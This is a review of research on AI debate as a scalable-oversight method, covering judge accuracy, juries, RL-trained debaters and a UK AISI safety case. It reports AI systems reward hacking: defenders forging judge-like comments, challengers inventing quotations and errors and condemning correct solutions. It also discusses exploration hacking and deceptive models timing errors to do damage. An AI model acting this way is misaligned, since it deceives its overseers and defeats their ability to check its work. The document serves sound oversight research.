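The maths results are weaker evidence for debate than the comparison with consultancy suggests. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 under consultancy and 0.746 under debate. Elasky and colleagues count this as a success because debate beat consultancy, but debate only corrected for the defender's explanations, which had misled the judge. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate did beat showing the judge the solution alone, though by much less than it beat consultancy.

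### What the judge does with a criticism

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. One is that the challenger is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the challenger to be better at checking solutions than at solving problems. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairings, where it solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of the solutions. But in the two pairings that gained nothing, the judge alone could classify solutions about as well as the challenger.

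For criticism to help, the judge must also treat it as a claim to check. Elasky and colleagues searched transcripts with correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own working. In the pairings that gained, it had done so at least 88% of the time in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. When a challenger spoke, these two judges tended to summarise what it had said instead of checking it.

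Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether either one matters without the other. The June update also casts doubt on how much even the better judges check. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the challenger was right and 0.466 when the challenger was wrong. Some of the difference is due to difficulty, because challengers make more mistakes on hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although they told it to work out the answer for itself.

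A judge that copies a good challenger will do well, but a developer could get the same result by asking the challenger directly. The judge is there in case the challenger lies, which this experiment did not test because the challenger was free to say what it thought. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented that the set-up sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial.

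### How often challengers find the fault

A challenger that thinks a program is wrong may not be able to show it. Sinha, Goel and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (February 2025), using 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each program, a model had to produce an input that made the program give the wrong output. A computer could check the input by running both the faulty program and a correct one on it.

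The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs although, judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 48% of the problems itself. Giving it a correct program for comparison raised its success rate only to 9.3%. Sinha and colleagues had chosen subtle bugs, like the one in Bentley's binary search. They preferred programs that had passed every official test before another contestant broke them, and they dropped any that random inputs could break.

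A counterexample that a computer has checked can't be wrong, so a challenger of this kind never faults a correct program. In the survival formula, *d* is 0.09 and *f* is 0. If 60% of programs are correct, the judge learns almost nothing from a program's survival, which raises its probability of being correct only to 62%.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the challengers of 2026 were much better at classifying solutions than o3-mini was at breaking programs, but these are different skills. If a challenger only says that a program is wrong, the judge can do little except trust it, whereas an input that breaks the program lets the judge see the fault. Developers can also train models to find counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a model that did this much better than general-purpose models in formal mathematics. That model's training set consists of about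 575,000 statements, each made by dropping an assumption from a known theorem, which can make the statement false (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, 2026).

Challengers also differ in how readily they object. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports an audit of AI solutions to science problems that looked for shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the analysis the problem was supposed to test. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Gemini and Claude mostly agreed on which solutions to flag. A developer who measured *d* and *f* for one of these models could not assume the same values for another. All the auditors tended to miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve.

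Checking individual steps was a poor way to find these shortcuts, since only about 42% of the solutions flagged by a step checker took one. A solver can find a number by repeatedly halving an interval, make no mistake in any step, and still avoid the reasoning the question asked for. A judge who checks one disputed step of such a solution would also find nothing wrong.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

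The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had no prior opinion because the questions were about stories they had never read. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side.

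The five experiments collected 507 human judgements. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a consultant assigned to argue for either statement, accuracy did not clearly change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people can tell which debater is right. The judges started below 50%, so a debate that left them guessing would also have raised their score. If all 92 people had tossed coins, their score would have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 58.4%, again not significantly above chance.

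Judges were more often correct when they were confident. About 61% of the judgements made after reading the debate were correct, including those of people who later discussed it in groups. Among judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these were only 28% of the total. A developer could accept the confident judgements and withhold the rest, as with questioning by a second model.

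Other experiments suggest that people may be too reassured by criticism that finds nothing. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language, Lojban. Everyone saw an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. These questions were a very mild form of challenge, since they didn't object to the answer.

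The questions did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Experts who reviewed the questions attached to GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the mistake.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." They treated the lack of a contradiction as evidence for the answer without asking how likely their search was to find an error. A newer model than GPT-4 might ask better questions, but that would not correct this habit.

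Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some participants had said that cross-examining the model helped. On the factual questions, however, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for the others. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues point out that people could have got the same overall result by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy would give no protection once the model knew more than they did about everything.

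### AI judges

When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, the results were mixed. Accuracy before and after reading a debate was:

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
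| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could lead them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma, a very small model, did no better than guessing after debate.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, so if anything the debate strengthened the assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Instructing a judge to hold a belief is an imperfect substitute for the judge really holding it, and the instruction may have conflicted with answering correctly.

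AI judges also respond to things that are irrelevant to the truth. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B reversed its preference 32% of the time when two answers swapped places, and the much stronger MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. Adding harmless padding to an answer had a similar effect, which was also smaller for the stronger judges. A defender could exploit these weaknesses to win without a better argument.

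### Juries

Several judges, like several challengers, are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If seven judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 3.3% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026) expresses this with a formula. For *K* judges, each with error rate ε, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

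ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. When ρ is 0, seven judges reduce the variance of a single judge by a factor of seven. When ρ is 0.95, they reduce it by only about 4%.

Measured correlations are closer to the bad case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of one MiniMax model. Mixing models helped less than it would if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where a specialised judging model was confident and wrong.

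Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by steering a debate towards a judge's systematic errors, and that diverse juries might prevent this. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, including one in which they grouped people's individual answers and counted votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when they weighted votes by confidence. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of this rise came from the debate rather than from voting. Group discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further.

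Voting among AI judges brought no significant improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion sometimes lowered accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Even when consensus was not required, judges who alone were right gave in to the others more often (25.8%) than judges who alone were wrong (17.7%).

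Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas explains the improvement.

Human jurors can also share errors. If most people misread the same kind of statistical claim, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict look more secure. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly correct for it.

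### Letting the two sides agree

In a debate with fixed positions, one side has to keep arguing for a wrong answer even after seeing that it is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models switch answers in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In each turn, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, then kept their own answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when the models agreed or after five turns. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

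Averaged over all conditions, the judge was right in the following shares of cases:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

With debate, these judges were no more accurate than if they had picked one of the two answers at random, which would have been right half the time. They were more accurate when the models never replied to each other.

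Disagreement resolution helped, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all of its errors came from the models agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The stronger model in each pair started with the right answer in 64.6% of cases on average. A developer who knew which model was stronger would therefore have done slightly better overall by always taking its initial answer than by using the protocol. For one of the two pairs, GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, the protocol did better than the stronger model alone.

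Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and accept that a dishonest one could defeat either protocol. Disagreement resolution seems especially vulnerable, because a challenger that concedes to a false claim leaves the judge with no objection to examine, and the judge in this experiment never looked for one. Its advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did about 3 to 4 percentage points better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the arguments.

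### Why the results differ

Experiments disagree partly because their judges can see different amounts of the evidence. When the debaters have a story that the judge hasn't read, a challenger can win by quoting a line the defender left out, and the judge only has to understand it. When nothing is hidden, the challenger has to notice something the judge missed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information. This fits their results, since their human judges lacked the facts and improved, while most of their AI judges already knew the facts and didn't improve. But hidden evidence isn't essential, since Elasky and colleagues found large gains on programs that the judge could read in full.

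How the consultant's position is chosen matters just as much. If experimenters assign it at random, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be correct 50% of the time. If the consultant argues for its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge will score 75%. A debate protocol in which judges scored 70% would therefore beat the first baseline but not the second. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with a leading model arguing for its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because they assigned the consultant's position.

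Assigning positions to debaters may also make debate look safer than it is. An earlier paper by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models argue less persuasively when they must defend an answer they think is wrong. This handicap helps the honest side, but a model that had learned to deceive, or that sincerely believed the wrong answer, might not have it.

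Results also depend on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. No one has mapped the range of gaps in which debate helps, if one exists. Most experiments test only a few pairings, and the paired models differ in more than ability. In Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the challenger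 and judge came from the same developer, so they may have shared blind spots.

The researcher who questioned Elasky and colleagues' set-up also objected to scoring judges by macro-F1, because it favours judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions, even when their choices are random. When half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Debate makes judges more likely to reject, so some of its advantage could come from the choice of score.

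Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference far smaller than the 0.14 they observed. They also used Youden's *J*, the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A random judge scores 0 on average, whatever proportion of answers it accepts. On this measure, debate was still significantly ahead in the five pairings where they had reported a gain. In plain accuracy, the gains on logic and code were 8 to 11 percentage points, smaller than the gains in macro-F1 but still substantial.

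Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that debate experiments of this kind do not generalise to other protocols. They may also not generalise to debaters under pressure to win. *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a small test on ten coding questions, in which the defender could write up to 20 solutions and submit the one most likely to win the judge's approval. With no challenger, a defender that made more attempts won more often but submitted fewer correct programs. A round of criticism removed this effect, and letting the defender reply raised accuracy further, although the small gains from more attempts were not statistically significant. Rebuttals that add nothing when the debaters argue normally may therefore matter when a defender selects answers for their chance of convincing the judge.

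## Training a model against a critic

Picking the most convincing of 20 solutions puts only mild pressure on a judge. Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on the judge, because each round makes the model more likely to produce whatever convinced the judge in the previous round. The 2018 proposal presented debate as a training method, but most researchers, including Elasky and colleagues, have tested debaters that were not trained to debate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from training both sides on the judge's verdicts.

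### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the experiment, one language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. As the defender, it solves a maths problem. As the challenger, it reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the defender's final answer is correct. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes favour the defender, it gets 0.75 and the challenger gets 0.25.

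The model learns by comparing such rewards, without an answer key. To train the challenger, the algorithm keeps one solution fixed, samples several critiques of it and has the judge vote on each. If a second critique wins five votes where the first won two, it receives a reward of 0.625, and training makes critiques like it more common and critiques like the first one rarer. To train the defender, the algorithm samples several solutions to one problem, each with its own critique, and favours the solutions that keep the most votes.

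When the solution is wrong, the challenger's best move is often to point out the real error. When the solution is right, the challenger gets almost no reward for being honest. If it confirms the answer, all eight of the judge's votes may go to the defender, leaving the challenger with a score of 0. If it invents an error and convinces the judge in just one vote, it scores 0.125. As the defender improves, more of its solutions are right, so the challenger more often faces cases in which only a false objection is rewarded.

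Kenton and colleagues used a default prompt that instructed the challenger to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. They also tried a prompt that instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The challenger often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under either prompt.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Earlier work had trained debaters on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Anthropic's 2023 update on debaters trained by self-play found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Arnesen, Rein and Michael's own training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. In OpenAI's 2024 prover-verifier games,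 a model learned to write solutions that a smaller model could check, but the training relied on an answer key.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the experiment. They used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run where it replaced the judge.

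To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and around 0 when the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is

(60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) ≈ 0.52

Suppose the defender learns to sound more convincing without getting more answers right, and the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The defender's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.96, while the coefficient falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

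At its best point in training, the defender solved these shares of the held-out problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no challenger | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The challenger therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The figures pool four runs with a challenger and three without, but only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

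The challenger made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without it, the defender's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts got worse. Adding the challenger kept the judge reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

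The transcripts show that a defender with no opponent learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent challenger. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A defender with an opponent didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain why debate kept the judge reliable.

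Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

The game also lacked one of the theoretical advantages of debate. In cross-examination, a challenger wins by showing that one step is false. In this game, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. An answer can be right even if one of the steps is false, so the judge might have to solve the problem to decide.

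### A weaker judge and a dishonest defender

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a challenger, the defender learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed this down, and letting the defender rebut the critique slowed it further. With both, the defender's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the stronger judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

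The debates were worse than one would expect from these accuracy figures. The challenger mostly bluffed, often in bold type and capitals. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the defender had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. The defender was just as emphatic in its rebuttals and accused the challenger in turn. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, but neither side had learned to argue the way supporters of debate hope.

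Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the defender to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a challenger, and accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak. They think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

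With the weaker judge, the challenger was also told to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training did not stop the challenger from inventing errors or the judge from believing them, although the defender's accuracy still rose. Both tests are mild, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is only following a prompt to deceive.

Two methods without a challenger did worse than the ordinary judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, and the defender learned to exploit this judge faster. The other made the defender write its solution in short numbered steps. The defender's accuracy peaked lower, perhaps because the format made the problem harder to solve, and then fell more steeply. In theory, writing out steps helps because a challenger can dispute one of them, but this method had no challenger.

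### Challengers that exploit the judge

The main debate runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, and the model lost reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a cap, critiques grew much longer and the challenger soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will normally end this way unless developers restrict the players.

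Lennie Wells and colleagues saw a similar failure in a concurrent experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The defender's accuracy rose during training and ended between the results for a judge alone and for an answer key. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the defender could no longer reply.

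The defender can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training depends on differences between rewards. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and each accepted solution earns a reward of 1. Correct solutions then earn 0.20 on average and wrong ones earn 0.05, so training still favours correct solutions.

A developer who wants only the defender's solutions might therefore tolerate a dishonest challenger. That would not work in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 plan for models already in use, where the user trusts an answer when the second model finds no flaw. If the challenger claimed to find a flaw in every answer, the user would never have a reason to trust one.

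The judge held up in one experiment but not in the other, and Qwen's existing ability at mathematics may help explain why. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most MATH problems and that its judgements of solutions left little room for improvement. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A challenger with little left to learn about mathematics can still learn to persuade. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' own challenger took over on harder problems until they capped its critiques. The challenger had the last word in both experiments, so having the last word can't by itself account for the difference. Wells and colleagues based their published curves on one random seed and described the results as preliminary.

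*Best-of-N* selection, a cheap substitute for training, raises the separate question of whether the challenger needs to learn at all. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player submitted the best of *n* random draws. If there are *N* candidates and the best has rank *N*, the chance of submitting the candidate with rank *r* is

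(*r*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*

With 50 critiques and ten draws, the strongest critique gets a probability of 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw.

Adding a challenger helped with proofs in Lean, as it had with coding questions, but also choosing the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on these tasks or on a set of visual puzzles. The researchers regard this as inconclusive. With ten draws, nearly 90% of the weight falls on ten of the 50 critiques, so the estimates become noisy when the challenger is strongest. They had also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, so the challenger often raised and withdrew several mistaken objections before reaching the real fault, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

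Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the challenger and defender must train together, because in preliminary runs the defender did no better with a challenger that didn't learn than with none. Both findings could be right. Selection can choose only among solutions that Sonnet already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can teach the defender a trick that works on many questions and that it would almost never have tried otherwise. A challenger that is also learning can adapt to such a trick. Kenton and colleagues found signs of such learning when they trained on a fifth of the problems, since skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did.

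| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | *debate with self play best of n optimization* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from samples |
| Tasks | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | Coding, visual puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Defender's accuracy | Higher than without a challenger, and stable | Higher than without a challenger, with the weaker judge | Usually higher with a challenger |
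| Main weakness | Needed a cap on critiques | Judge rejected correct solutions | Too noisy to show small effects of a stronger challenger |

### Keeping the challenger honest

Allowing the challenger to agree has little effect if agreement isn't rewarded, as the "honest broker" prompt showed. A developer could reward it by offering a draw worth 0.5 to each side. A challenger facing a correct solution would then accept a draw whenever it expected to win fewer than four of the eight votes. But it would also accept a draw when the solution was wrong and the error was hard to explain, so the wrong solution would earn 0.5. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with draws did no better than training without a challenger.

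A developer with an answer key can base the challenger's reward directly on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this in two ways, keeping the defender fixed. The challenger became reasonably good at classifying solutions when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. So the model could learn to recognise wrong answers, and much of the difficulty lay in convincing the judge that they were wrong. This training isn't available for the tasks that need debate most, because they have no answer key.

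A rebuttal lets the defender expose a false objection. Rebuttals helped the weaker judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, and in the selection experiment they raised accuracy on coding and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. They are less useful if the challenger gets another turn, because the challenger can then make a new accusation that no one answers. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising the challenger heavily when the defender shows that an objection is spurious. Demski's scoring includes a similar penalty. Such penalties also risk deterring true objections.

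Length limits are the only restriction that Kenton and colleagues credit with stopping the takeover in their runs. The limits counter one weakness, the judge's preference for long answers, but they also restrict what the challenger can explain. A challenger can point out an addition error in 50 words, but it may need several hundred to explain why a proof misuses a theorem. At 150 words, the challenger was already becoming more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the defender's accuracy remained stable.

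In 2025, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek were training a model to grade mathematical proofs, and tried adding a second critic to check its critiques. A grader rewarded only for the right grade can correctly mark down a faulty proof while describing errors that aren't there. The second critic reads the proof and the grader's comments and checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. Its score is part of the grader's reward, so inventing errors lowers that reward even when the grade is right. This addresses false objections more directly than a word limit does. But Shao and colleagues started from proofs that experts had graded, and a developer without such grades would need some other reason to trust the second critic.

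### The safety case from UK AISI

Even a challenger that never lied would not by itself make a model safe to use. In May 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case for a model trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this sketch, an AI company uses the model for its own research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

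The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and its argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the model is in use, because debate training continues.
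4. A model with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim fails if the model engages in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a challenger might have a good objection but never raise it, to keep people from hearing it. UK AISI has no reliable way to rule this out. One possible test is to keep the defender fixed and train the challenger further. If the defender's reward barely falls, the defender probably wasn't avoiding better strategies.

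As a related check, Kenton and colleagues paired earlier versions of each player with later versions of the other. The defender seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the challenger after about 25%. Training had therefore more or less levelled off, but this check can't reveal a better strategy that neither player tried.

The second claim requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides, even when neither has unlimited computing power. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, which limits it to stable arguments. In the one trial with language models so far, by Guan and Hou, neither side learned its role. Kenton and colleagues used a simpler game, which ended with a dishonest challenger, so their result doesn't show that training can reach the kind of equilibrium the sketch requires.

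The claim also assumes that people's judgements are reliable on the questions that decide debates. The sketch leaves out questions of value and restricts the model to research questions on which UK AISI expects people to be less systematically biased.

Kenton and colleagues' results are more encouraging for the third claim. A company that keeps training a model while using it needs a reward that doesn't degrade the model over time. In their experiment, rewards from a judge alone degraded the model, and debate mostly prevented this for as long as they trained.

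The fourth claim relies on low stakes. If ε is one in a thousand and the isolated copy takes 20,000 actions before each reset, about 20 of those actions would be bad on average. The company has a wide margin if serious harm would require 500 bad actions working together, but the argument fails if a single one is enough. A limit on the average error rate also doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so a deceptive model could save them for the moments when they do the most damage. The resets and the lack of an outside connection are meant to limit what such a model could achieve.

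The final paper gets an extra check because it leaves the data centre. The company trains a version of the model to look for untrue claims in the paper, runs several debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate has a 20% chance of passing a false paper and the mistakes are independent, all five of five debates would pass it about 0.03% of the time, but repeating the debate doesn't help if every debate misses the same error. Under the same assumption of independence, a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77% of the time.

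UK AISI doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. It supports continuing the work because it considers the missing parts well-defined research problems. If the reward were mostly trustworthy, a developer would only have to show that the model isn't passing up rewards it could have earned, without having to define or detect scheming.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and showed how much they disagreed by how high they held a hand. Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

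By then, Irving had left UK AISI and co-founded Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a research organisation working on superintelligence alignment. Irving's reasons for optimism about debate appear in the 2025 safety case, which Irving helped to write. Theory suggests that honest play can be the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits. Researchers seem able to make progress on the remaining obstacles, such as exploration hacking. The first systems to supervise also need not be extremely superhuman, because their job would be to help with further alignment research.

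In the 2021 comment on Ngo's essay, Yudkowsky objected that an AI searching for the arguments people rate highest would find ones that exploit their mistakes. Much the same thing happened in the training runs without a challenger. The model learned to forge comments that looked like the judge's, and the judge accepted them.

Adding an opponent stopped the forgeries, as Ngo had hoped it might. But the challenger was also searching for tricks, and it found long critiques and, with the weaker judge, invented quotations. The researchers could recognise both and restrict at least the length. A much stronger model might find tricks that people don't recognise.

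The judge and the debaters in that experiment came from the same family of models and were not far apart in ability, so the result provides little evidence about superintelligence. Kenton and colleagues accept that people supervising a superhuman AI could face different kinds of failure. They also suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability small. They have tested one such step, on problems with an answer key, though their announcement of the result presents debate as a possible way to supervise tasks without clear answers. If errors passed from each judge to the model it trained, they could build up over several generations even if every gap were small.

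Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions. A company would have to choose the right word limits, prompts and judges for tasks where it has no answer key. On those tasks, a challenger that misleads the judge can earn the same rewards as one that corrects the judge.
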